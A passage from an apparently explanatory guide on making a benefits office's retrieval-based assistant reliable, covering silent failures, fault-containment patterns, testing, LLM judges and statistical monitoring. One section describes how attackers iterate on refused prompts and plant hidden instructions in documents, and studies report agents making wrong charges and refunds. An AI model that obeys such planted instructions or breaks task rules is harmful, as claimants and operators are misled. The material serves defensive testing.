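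In 34% of incidents, a failure grew as it passed through other parts. For example, in eight of the ten incidents with slow tools, one tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60% to 80% within minutes because the coordinating software kept each request open while it waited. In another incident, a tool returned a malformed response and the system kept retrying all weekend, which cost $2,400. Retrieval failures also increased the model's errors, by a factor of 2.3 according to Paul and Nandy. This is further evidence against multiplying separate component scores.

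Silent degradation, in which answers get worse while every health check passes, occurred in 51% of incidents. It took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. At 10,000 messages a week, the benefits office would receive about 12 messages before detecting a crash and 6,000 before detecting silent degradation. The true average is probably longer than 4.2 days, because the sample can't include failures that nobody has found yet.

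*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent incidents in a personal assistant that had more than 4,000 automated tests. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output discovered about 70% of them. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page where the assistant expected news. The model turned the error messages into a confident report of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it in a routine digest. The study covers one system with one operator, but *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness at Microsoft. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in its generative AI services up to February 2024, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview,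 which may explain some of the gap.

Several small faults can also overlap and hide one another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding assistant worse in March and April 2026. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and end-to-end tests, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

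### Nine days of mismatched embeddings

One of the company incidents in Paul and Nandy's collection shows how a silent failure passes from part to part.

1. The system used one embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, for both its documents and its users' questions. The average cosine similarity between a question and the retrieved passages was 0.78.
2. A scheduled job rebuilt the index and switched to a newer model, text-embedding-3-small, for the documents. Nobody updated the part that embeds the questions.
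3. Both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so the software could still compare them and raised no error. But the numbers no longer had the same meaning, and average similarity fell to 0.41.
4. The retriever still returned its usual number of passages.
5. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents.
6. After nine days, a user complained and the company investigated.

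At the benefits office, nearly 13,000 messages would arrive in nine days. The harm a mismatch does to retrieval depends on the two models. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) searched old text indexes with questions embedded by a newer model and recovered 59% to 72% of normal recall for one pair of models, but only 21% for a much less similar pair. The milder case may be harder to notice because many answers are still right.

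Paul and Nandy describe a separate incident that lasted eleven days. An index rebuild changed how the system scaled its embeddings, which made 40% of the top results irrelevant. Answer quality, measured by F1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59 while every health check passed.

### Five ways to contain a fault

Paul and Nandy propose five design patterns to stop such faults from spreading. One is a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a part that keeps failing. In their version, it opens after five failures in 30 seconds, and for the next 30 seconds the system returns a prepared response instead of waiting. If the county's search step stopped working, the assistant could immediately offer a caseworker. For an AI system, the breaker also has to monitor a measure of quality, such as the relevance of retrieved passages, because most AI failures produce a technically successful response.

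Quality gates check the content that passes from one part to the next. One gate holds back the retrieved passages if their average similarity to the question is below 0.62. This would have caught the mismatched embeddings, although the right threshold depends on the embedding model. A second gate checks whether the answer is grounded in the retrieved passages, but it still can't detect when the passages themselves are bad.

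Isolation gives each part of the system its own memory, connections and request limit, so a slow tool for looking up forms can use up its share without stopping the search step.

Semantic validators check whether a value or an answer makes sense. An earnings limit of $20,000 a week, for example, is a valid number but not one a benefits office would set. Typed interfaces check the form of the data. If the index stores an expiry date as 04/01/2026, one component may read it as 1 April and another as 4 January, and an expired rule could pass as current. An interface that accepts only one date format would reject the entry before that happened.

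To test these patterns, Paul and Nandy built a system of six parts: a router, a retriever, a reranker, a language model, a set of four tools and the software that coordinates them. They deliberately caused 23 faults, one for each type in their taxonomy, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each pattern.

| Pattern | Measured effect | Added delay or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | A fault reached 0.4 other parts on average instead of 3.8 (down 89%) | Under 2 ms |
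| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms (median) |
| Isolation | A fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% (down 64%) | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validators | Caught 81% of the errors in meaning that format checks had passed | 80 to 150 ms |
| Typed interfaces | Prevented 92% of integration failures | 5 to 15 ms at each connection |

Systems with at least three of the patterns recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for those with only unstructured monitoring. The delays the gates add are small for an assistant that takes several seconds to write an answer. Where speed matters more, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gates in the background to raise alerts, and blocking only high-stakes outputs. Answers about eligibility would belong in that group.

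### How far to trust these results

The percentages come from one test system with older and fairly small models. The faults and remedies came from the same taxonomy, so the tests show how well the patterns handle failures their designers already had in mind. The company incidents came from only a few organisations, and the open-source ones mostly from two toolkits. The value of a single pattern is also unclear, because the paper states that one pattern helps with at most 40% of failure types, while Paul and Nandy's slides give 40% as the largest reduction in recovery time.

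The recovery times are hard to apply to silent failures. Even the weakest systems in the test recovered in under half an hour, but in the real incidents it took days just to notice that the answers had become worse. The 71% reduction therefore probably applies more to faults that trigger an alarm than to silent ones.

Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they should have compared their patterns with simply retrying after a failure, as many companies do. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, made this kind of comparison for their own recovery method, using simulated tools. Without recovery, the system completed 70.1% of tasks. Plain retries raised this to 94.5%, and choosing a remedy to suit each fault raised it to 98.8%. Since retries alone achieved most of the gain, Paul and Nandy's patterns might look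 less impressive when compared with retries.

Retrying does little about silent faults, however. When Suresh Babu and Agrawal made tools return plausible but wrong results, 13% to 18% of the outputs from systems that didn't verify those results were wrong, and the systems didn't detect the errors. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agent set-ups with one fault at a time. On the weakest, retrying raised success after a timeout from 3 cases in 10 to all 10, but success with outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every remedy they tried. When they asked for India's current population and supplied the 2011 census figure, three of the five set-ups presented it as current, even though the data included the year.

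Retries also fail when a fault is permanent. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with faults in the same proportions as in public reports on 1,774 collections of software tools. About 91% of these faults persisted until someone fixed them, though such reports probably over-represent lasting problems. With these faults, the agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion, so the office can't count on a bigger model to compensate for faults in its tools.

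A fault can also spread to the benefits office's caseworkers, who take over when the automated remedies run out. The assistant averages about 60 messages an hour. If it hands every message to caseworkers for an hour and each takes ten minutes, it creates ten hours of work. Caseworkers who look up the rules in the same faulty index will also find the wrong passage, so they need a copy of the current rules that they can open without using the index.

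## Testing before release

The benefits office has to test both the assistant's parts and the whole system before claimants use it. The office can combine four types of test, which tend to miss different problems.

| Type of test | What testers do | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Check one part alone, such as whether the search step finds the right chunks | Faults that arise when parts interact |
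| End-to-end test | Send questions through the whole system and grade what the claimant would read | The part that caused each error |
| Adversarial test | Deliberately try to make the system misbehave | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Staged pilot | Admit real users gradually while staff check the answers | Rare errors, and errors that nobody notices |

### Why good component scores don't guarantee good answers

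*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating AI agents. It concludes that testing components and some of the connections between them isn't enough to support a claim about the whole system, because failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools and users interact.

The same problem occurs in a simple RAG system. Software often trims the retrieved passages to a length limit before the model reads them. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) examined 7,739 test runs in which the search step scored perfectly, meaning it found every passage the question needed. In 27% of them, the trimmed text no longer contained the expected answer. The model's answer was exactly right in 50% of runs when the expected answer survived trimming and in 11% when it didn't. A normal system should lose fewer answers. Bala's limit of about 160 tokens was far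 tighter than most offices would set, and some of the answers counted as lost were still in the text with different wording.

A model can also answer incorrectly when the search has found the right passages. *RARE* (2026) reports results for questions that GPT-5 Mini couldn't answer from memory but for which the search found everything necessary. The model answered 82% to 83% of these questions correctly in finance and law, and 71% in patents. An office with a perfect search score could therefore get about one in six such legal questions wrong.

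Systems with the same end-to-end accuracy can behave very differently when the search fails. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) tested three small models with the same search step on questions that people had typed into Google. They counted a model's behaviour as appropriate if the model answered correctly when the retrieved passages were sufficient and abstained when they weren't.

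| Model | Correct answers | Abstained when the search failed | Behaved appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

The accuracy figures are low partly because an answer had to match the reference exactly. They are almost identical for the two models, even though Apertus nearly always answered when the passages were inadequate and Qwen abstained about half the time. The benefits office should therefore record, for each test question, whether the passages were sufficient, whether the assistant abstained and whether its answer was right. Specialists may have time to label only some of this. Von Däniken and colleagues found that labels for the passages are more useful for assessing appropriate behaviour, while labels for the answers are more useful for assessing accuracy.

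### Locating a fault with perfect retrieval

Testers can find where errors begin by replacing one part of the system with a perfect substitute. Suppose the assistant answers 820 of 1,000 test questions correctly. A benefits specialist then picks the right passages for each question, and the testers rerun the questions with those passages.

| Where the hand-picked passages enter | Correct answers | Gain |
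|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (normal operation) | 820 | |
| After the search, before reranking and trimming | 900 | 80 |
| Directly in the model's prompt | 940 | 40 |

Retrieval accounts for about 120 of the 180 wrong answers, with 80 from the search and 40 from reranking and trimming. The model accounts for the other 60. The testers should also compare the runs question by question, because a net gain of 80 correct answers could mean that 90 answers improved and 10 got worse.

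*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on 609 news articles. In one condition, models received every article that contained a necessary fact, mixed with 20 others. In the other, they received the ten passages ranked highest by a search of all 609 articles. Scores were 22 to 44 points lower with the search, which usually found at least one relevant passage but often missed others that the question required. This would be a serious weakness for a question about part-time work that needs four passages. The test used only 50 questions. The models also saw whole articles in one condition and fragments in the other, so some of the gap may come from cutting up the articles.

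The method also works for other parts. If testers give the output filter answers written by specialists and it withholds 5% of them, the fault lies in the filter. The method works less well for agents that search several times. As *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out, changing the results of an early search can change the questions the agent asks later, so the substitute also alters the rest of the run.

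### Reference answers

Graders need a reference answer to compare with the assistant's answer to each test question. A benefits specialist should write down the facts that a good answer must contain, the mistakes that would make it fail, and the rule and date it relies on. For the question about part-time work, the list would include the exception for disability payments, because a grader might not otherwise notice that an answer had left it out. Some reference answers should require the assistant to abstain or ask the claimant a question.

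Test questions should come from real messages where possible, with personal data removed. Specialists can add questions with false premises and questions that the documents don't cover. The documents should be real too. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes 72,000 automated test runs on 24 configurations, in which real PDFs exposed substantially more failures than documents generated for the test. Developers should see only some of the questions, or they may tune the assistant to the test.

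Non-experts make poor graders because a wrong answer can look professional. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 with retrieval reached 88.4% accuracy in one part of the evaluation, but the models did badly at writing a judgment. The examiners said non-experts could mistake some drafts for professional work, yet less than 40% of the legal reasoning was correct. Another language model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'.

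### Language models as judges

A specialist who spends five minutes on each answer needs about 83 hours to grade 1,000 answers. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades each answer after reading it with the question and usually a reference answer or the source passages. This makes it practical to repeat the test after every change, but LLM judges are biased. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) lists known effects of an answer's position, length and style, as well as a preference for text that is familiar or that the judge's own model wrote. Testers can reduce the position effect by showing the judge the texts in both orders and averaging the grades.

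Selvam and Ghosh tested whether models are more lenient when judging their own answers. They planted a false claim in the passages for each of 275 questions and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer from the altered text. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages. The models were 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch a planted error in their own answers than in the other models' answers, a difference that could easily be chance. When an answer simply repeated the planted claim, the judges missed the error about 15% of the time.

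Judges also vary in quality. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three human graders on 1,994 answers, some written with retrieved passages and some without. For 36 of the models, grades correlated strongly with the human average, but only 27 agreed with individual human graders at least about as closely as those graders agreed with each other. Correlation is too weak a test, because a judge that marks every answer half a grade too low can still rank the answers perfectly. Newer models weren't always better. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a version of GPT-5.

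How closely automated judges agree with people also depends on the task. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), they agreed almost perfectly because the expected answers were well defined, such as numbers and dates. Judging whether a passage supports a sentence is harder. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and human assessors chose the same label (full, partial or no support) in only 56% of 6,742 cases. GPT-4o chose "no support" in 18% of cases, while the assessors chose it in 35%.

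Human grades can be wrong too. Another person who re-examined 537 of the sentence-passage pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors. In a separate set of cases, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may be because the label influenced them. The office should have two specialists grade independently, without seeing the judge's label, and then settle their disagreements.

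A second model judge can't replace these human grades, because model judges share errors too. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test on research ethics, the judges GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each other 96% of the time, but each agreed with the human majority only about 91%.

### Correcting a judge's score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for a judge's errors with a formula from 1978, which statisticians also use for imperfect medical tests. Let *p* be the true share of good answers and *q* the share that the judge passes. Se (sensitivity) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and Sp (specificity) is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so

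*q* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 92% of the assistant's answers, and specialists have found that it passes 98% of good answers but fails only 60% of bad ones.

*p* = (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.58 = 89.7%

Out of 10,000 messages a week, the assistant would give about 1,030 wrong answers instead of the 800 that the judge's score suggests. This judge also understates improvements. If true accuracy rose by ten points, the pass rate would rise by only 5.8 points.

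von Däniken and colleagues found a much larger error with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It passed 88% to 94% of right answers but also 32% to 43% of wrong ones, so it put the success rate of three systems at 52% to 57% when the true rate was 30% to 33%. The gap may be somewhat too large, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the reference exactly. Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge passed 62.1% of answers to legal questions while human graders accepted 72.0%. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. Its Se was 85% and its Sp 97%, and putting these into the formula recovers the human figure of 72%.

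The office has to estimate Se and Sp from answers that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. If the estimates above came from 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge graded 1,000 others, the 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' formula would run from about 85% to 97%. Specialists who graded 200 random answers would get a narrower interval, about four points either way. For a system that is right about 90% of the time, the formula implies that a judge must be about 93% accurate on both good and bad answers before it improves on the same number of human grades.

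von Däniken and colleagues saw how little a weak judge adds. They started with 200 human-graded answers and added 5,000 graded by the judge, which narrowed the interval for accuracy only from 12.5 points wide to 11.5. A judge is more useful for comparing many versions of a system. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), testers can in principle use the same estimates of Se and Sp for different models, provided that the judge makes errors at the same rates on each. That may not hold if a new model's mistakes are subtler.

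When Se + Sp is close to 1, the judge hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and the formula becomes unstable because it divides by a number near zero. The formula is also unreliable when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes one dataset for which specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

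### How many questions to ask

If the assistant answers a share *p* of *n* random questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. The margin is 5.9 points with 100 questions and 0.9 with 4,000. It covers only chance variation in which questions were selected, not grading errors, and it assumes that the questions are a random sample of what claimants ask. A thousand questions made by rewording 50 originals contain much less information than 1,000 separate messages. These points also apply to the accuracy figures that governments publish for their own assistants.

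The formula fails when a test finds no errors, since it then gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. If 1,000 random questions produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 30 dangerous answers a week. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 of their judges' apparent false alarms and found that none was actually a false alarm. Even if those 25 were a random sample, up to 12% of the apparent false alarms could be real ones.

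### Why attackers break the rule

In an adversarial test, people try to make the assistant reveal personal data, follow instructions hidden in a document or give harmful answers. If none of 1,000 prepared attacks succeeds, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source.

An attacker can read each refusal, change the wording and try again, so the attempts aren't a random sample. Even an attacker who learns nothing from refusals, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and a script can send that many in an afternoon. Once a message works, the attacker can send it repeatedly or publish it, and its success rate may be close to 100%.

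The office should give its testers time to adapt and let them see how the filters work, since a determined attacker may learn this too. The testers should report what they tried, for how long and with what access, and what damage a successful attack could do. When they find a weakness, they should test variations of the attack after the repair, because a filter may block only the exact wording they reported.

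### Repeated runs and the wider reliability profile

Honest users can get different results too. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study first appeared in February 2026, divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

| Dimension | Metrics | Main results |
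|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money | Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. They chose similar actions but in varying order. |
| Robustness | Performance after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Rewording caused more trouble than tool failures or new formats. |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer service but not on research tasks. |
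| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of violations | The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. An office that hands uncertain cases to people should care most about discrimination. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases to hand over.

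Results varied between runs even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only one agent set-up for each group of tasks and did not include deliberate attacks. It also relied on a language model to identify safety violations, so its safety figures have the same weaknesses as other results from LLM judges.

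If a system answers question *i* correctly with probability *pᵢ*, and each run is independent, its chance of being right *k* times in a row is *pᵢᵏ*. Testers average this over all the questions. A system that is right 90% of the time on every question has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of giving five right answers in a row. A system that is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth scores 90% however often testers repeat the questions.

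Both systems give 1,000 wrong answers a week at the benefits office, but the first may give different answers to two people in the same situation, which is hard for a public office to defend. A test that asks each question once can't detect this difference. The office could ask 1,000 questions once to measure accuracy, then repeat a random 200 of them five times to measure consistency.

### Staged pilots

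Test questions can't fully show what will happen when claimants use the assistant, such as how they respond to a follow-up question or whether they misread a correct answer. The office can first have the assistant draft answers to real messages and show the drafts only to staff. Caseworkers can then use the drafts in their own replies. After that, the assistant might answer 5% of claimants directly, or 500 messages a week.

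The office should decide in advance which results would justify each step and which would stop the pilot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot. Pan and colleagues describe draft NIST guidance that likewise sets objectives before any measurement.

A pilot can produce dangerous answers that nobody notices. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a four-week pilot with 2,000 messages has an 86% chance of producing at least one. But if staff read only 200 of the answers, they have just an 18% chance of seeing one. Staff should read every answer about eligibility or deadlines and a random sample of the rest.

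### Weighting errors by consequence

Suppose the office tests two versions of its assistant on 1,000 questions. Its specialists give a weight of 1 to errors that waste a little time, 10 to those that delay a payment and 100 to those that could cause someone to lose their home.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors (weight 1) | 80 | 40 |
| Serious errors (weight 10) | 18 | 24 |
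| Severe errors (weight 100) | 2 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Weighted cost | 460 | 880 |

Version B is more accurate but does almost twice the harm. The harm comparison depends on how errors are weighted by severity. With the weights Rabanser and colleagues use (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity), Version B does slightly less harm, scoring 28 against 31. The office should therefore agree on its weights before anyone sees the results. It should also set a separate limit on severe errors, so that many small improvements can't make up for them.

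Severe errors are rare, so their rate is hard to measure. The difference between two and six severe errors in 1,000 answers could easily be chance. To support a claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, the office would need to test about 3,000 random questions and find no severe errors. It can use its graders' time better by testing the riskiest subjects separately, with more questions on each.

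Weights can also reward an assistant for abstaining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* gives one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and minus four for a wrong answer. It deliberately includes questions that a product's documents don't cover, and it also takes away four points for answering one of these, even if the answer is true. Under these rules, a product with 96.8% accuracy scored 0.79 per question and one with 94.8% scored 0.86. The more accurate product abstained on only 0.2% of questions and tried to answer 53 of the 54 that its documents didn't cover. The difference in scores narrowly missed statistical significance, so it doesn't prove the second product is better.

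### Testing each language and group

An overall score can also hide poor service to a small group, and a random test may include too few of that group's messages to reveal the problem. If 5% of the office's messages are in Spanish, a random test of 1,000 messages would include only about 50 in Spanish. If the system answered 40 of those 50 correctly, its true accuracy for Spanish could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

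The office should therefore draw a separate sample for each language. With 400 Spanish messages, the margin of error falls to about four points. The office then has to weight each language by its share of real traffic when it calculates the overall score, or the extra Spanish messages would count too heavily. The Spanish sample should use messages that Spanish speakers wrote, since translated English questions may miss the subjects they ask about and the words they use.

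The same applies to other groups, such as people who make many spelling mistakes or describe their situation without official terms. For each group, the office should look at severe errors as well as accuracy.

Graders can create a false difference between groups or hide a real one. In *SciIntBench*, agreement between judges and people varied with how the request was worded. A judge that is stricter with Spanish answers would make the assistant look worse in Spanish than it is, so the office needs bilingual specialists to estimate Se and Sp separately for Spanish. If the corrected accuracy in Spanish is still low, the office can send those questions to bilingual caseworkers until it improves.

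## Monitoring and control of changes

Test results describe the benefits assistant as it was when tested. After release, the office edits its guidance, claimants ask about new things, and the supplier may change the model. In *RAGOps*, Xu and colleagues describe running such a system as two connected cycles.

*RAGOps* describes two cycles, one for the software and one for the documents. In the software cycle, the team plans a change, builds it, tests it, releases it, monitors it and uses the results to plan the next one. In the document cycle, the team collects new and edited pages, checks them for errors, duplicates and contradictions, stores dated versions, updates the index and tests the answers again. The document cycle repeats much more often, since an office may edit pages every day but replace its reranker once a year. The framework is conceptual and illustrated with two applications,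 so it provides no evidence of how many failures it prevents.

### What to record about each request

A trace records one request's path through the system. When a claimant disputes an old answer, the trace should show what each part received and returned.

| Part of the trace | What it contains | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A unique number, the time, the language, the user's role, and the message before and after any rewriting | What the claimant asked |
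| Versions | The model and its settings, prompt, embedding model, index, reranker, filters and thresholds | Which configuration answered |
| Retrieval | Each passage's number, date and score, the order before and after reranking, and the text that reached the model | Whether the model saw the right rule |
| Filters | Every score and decision, and whether a filter or the model refused | Why the system blocked or changed something |
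| Output | The draft, the final answer, its citations and any tool requests | What the claimant read |
| Human action | Who reviewed, edited or took over the case, when, and what they decided | What staff changed |

Every component has to log the same request number, or nobody can match the logs that belong to one request. Practitioners often complain about scattered logs, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) based on three workshops and 87 papers.

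Recording the model's version is difficult because many suppliers offer names that point to whichever version is current. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine suppliers and found that all offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The office should therefore request a fixed version and log the identifier returned with each answer. Even then, it has to trust the supplier, because none of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering them was the one in the published safety tests.

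Traces contain sensitive details, so storing less trace data protects claimants but makes faults harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about a hosted model that degraded in 2025, reports that the company's privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

The office can reduce this conflict by keeping different parts of the trace for different periods. It might delete messages and answers once the time for appeals has passed, but keep versions, passage numbers and filter decisions for longer. A trace can also point to a dated copy of the index instead of copying every passage. Some risk remains, because times and details of activity can identify a person even without a name. Removing personal details before review can also hide errors. If software deletes "I get a disability payment" from a message, a grader may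 approve an answer that omits the exception for people who receive such payments.

### What each signal reveals

Technical signals, such as delay and error messages, show whether the service is running, and quality signals show whether its answers are good. The office also sends fixed test questions on a schedule to check whether the system's behavior has changed.

| Signal | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
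|---|---|---|
| Delay, errors and cost | Crashes, slow tools, endless retries | Fluent wrong answers |
| Similarity of retrieved passages | Mismatched embeddings, questions on new subjects | An expired page that matches the question well |
| Groundedness | Statements the model has added | Errors in the passages, and omissions |
| Abstentions and blocked messages | A filter that has become too strict, missing guidance | Confident wrong answers |
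| Complaints and caseworkers' corrections | Errors that people notice | Errors that claimants believe |
| Graded random sample | Wrong or incomplete answers to current questions | Rare errors, and errors the graders make themselves |
| Fixed test questions | Effects of a changed model, prompt or index | Problems with questions not on the list |

Technical alarms do little to detect a supplier's unannounced update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the time to detect one at between a day and several weeks. The average of 4.2 days for silent failures in Paul and Nandy's incidents falls within that range. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that no longer always lists non-stop flights first, although its instructions require it to. No error appears, and weeks pass before falling satisfaction scores reveal the pattern.

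Comparing the graded sample with the fixed questions can narrow down the cause of a decline. If results on the graded sample get worse while those on the fixed questions stay steady, claimants are probably asking about something new. If both get worse, something in the system has probably changed. The fixed questions can raise a false alarm after a change in the law, when the assistant gives the new rule but the reference answer still contains the old one. A dated series of answers would show when a change like the one on America.gov began.

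The fixed set of test questions must be updated as users' questions change. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing the embeddings of live questions with those of the test questions and expanding the test set when, for example, fewer than 85% of live questions have a close match in it. The Government Digital Service uses software to flag possible problems in GOV.UK Chat for people to review, and says that systematically reading conversation logs was central to finding faults.

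A much cheaper test can detect that a hosted model has changed, though not whether its answers are worse. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some suppliers return the highest of these. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, an average of about one per endpoint every fourteen months. At one OpenAI model's prices, the check would cost 14 cents a year.

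No supplier confirmed any of these changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also needs suppliers to return the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace did so. Where the method works, the office could run its full set of fixed questions whenever the probabilities shift.

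### How long a rise in errors takes to show

Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are normally wrong and a bad change doubles this to 10%. The office receives about 1,430 messages a day, so claimants now get 71 more wrong answers every day. Benefits specialists grade 50 random answers daily and plot the number of errors on a control chart. The chart has an alarm limit that normal variation rarely reaches, usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the average:

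limit = *np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*))

With *n* = 50 answers and a normal error rate *p* of 5%, the limit is 2.5 + 3 × 1.54 = 7.1, so eight errors in a day's sample set off the alarm. If the error rate doubles, a day's sample contains five errors on average, and the chance of eight or more is 12.2%. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1/0.122, or about 8 days, during which claimants receive nearly 600 extra wrong answers.

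Grading 200 answers a day cuts the wait to about 2 days, but at five minutes per answer it takes almost 17 hours of specialists' time a day instead of four.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart gets more out of the same 50 answers by adding up small excesses from one day to the next. If *x* is the day's number of errors, the running total is

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − *k*)

The chart subtracts a reference value, *k*, each day so that the total stays near zero in normal times. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* above the normal average by half the shift it is meant to detect. The office wants to detect a rise from 2.5 errors a day to 5, which gives a *k* of 3.75, rounded to 4. It sets the alarm at a total of 5.

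Suppose there are 3, 6, 5 and 7 errors on four successive days. The running total is 0, 2, 3 and then 6, which triggers the alarm on the fourth day. The ordinary chart does not signal because no single day had as many as eight errors.

| Daily check | Alarm | Average wait after errors double | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers, ordinary chart | 8 errors in a day | 8.2 days | 310 days |
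| 200 answers, ordinary chart | 20 errors in a day | 1.9 days | 375 days |
| 50 answers, CUSUM chart | Running total of 5 | 5.1 days | 400 days |

The CUSUM chart is faster here and raises fewer false alarms. If the error rate rises only to 7.5%, it takes an average of 18 days to signal the change, compared with 32 for the ordinary chart. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, CUSUM charts have the advantage for shifts of half to two standard deviations, and a doubling of the error rate in this example is a shift of 1.6. The ordinary chart can react sooner to a sudden large failure. A day with eight errors after a quiet week would trigger it, but would bring the CUSUM chart's running total only to 4.

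These figures assume that the answers are a random sample and that the normal error rate is 5%. If it is 6%, the ordinary chart with 50 answers gives a false alarm about every 107 days instead of every 310. The office therefore needs a good estimate of the normal rate before it sets the limit. Rao and colleagues list setting such baselines among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

An LLM judge can grade many more answers. If the true error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the rate reported by the judge in the earlier example would rise only from 4.9% to 7.8%. If the judge grades 1,000 answers a day, that rise would still trigger a three-sigma alarm within a day or two on average. A judge too weak to measure accuracy can therefore still detect a change in it, as long as the judge and the kinds of mistakes being made stay the same.

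### Why complaints and ratings mislead

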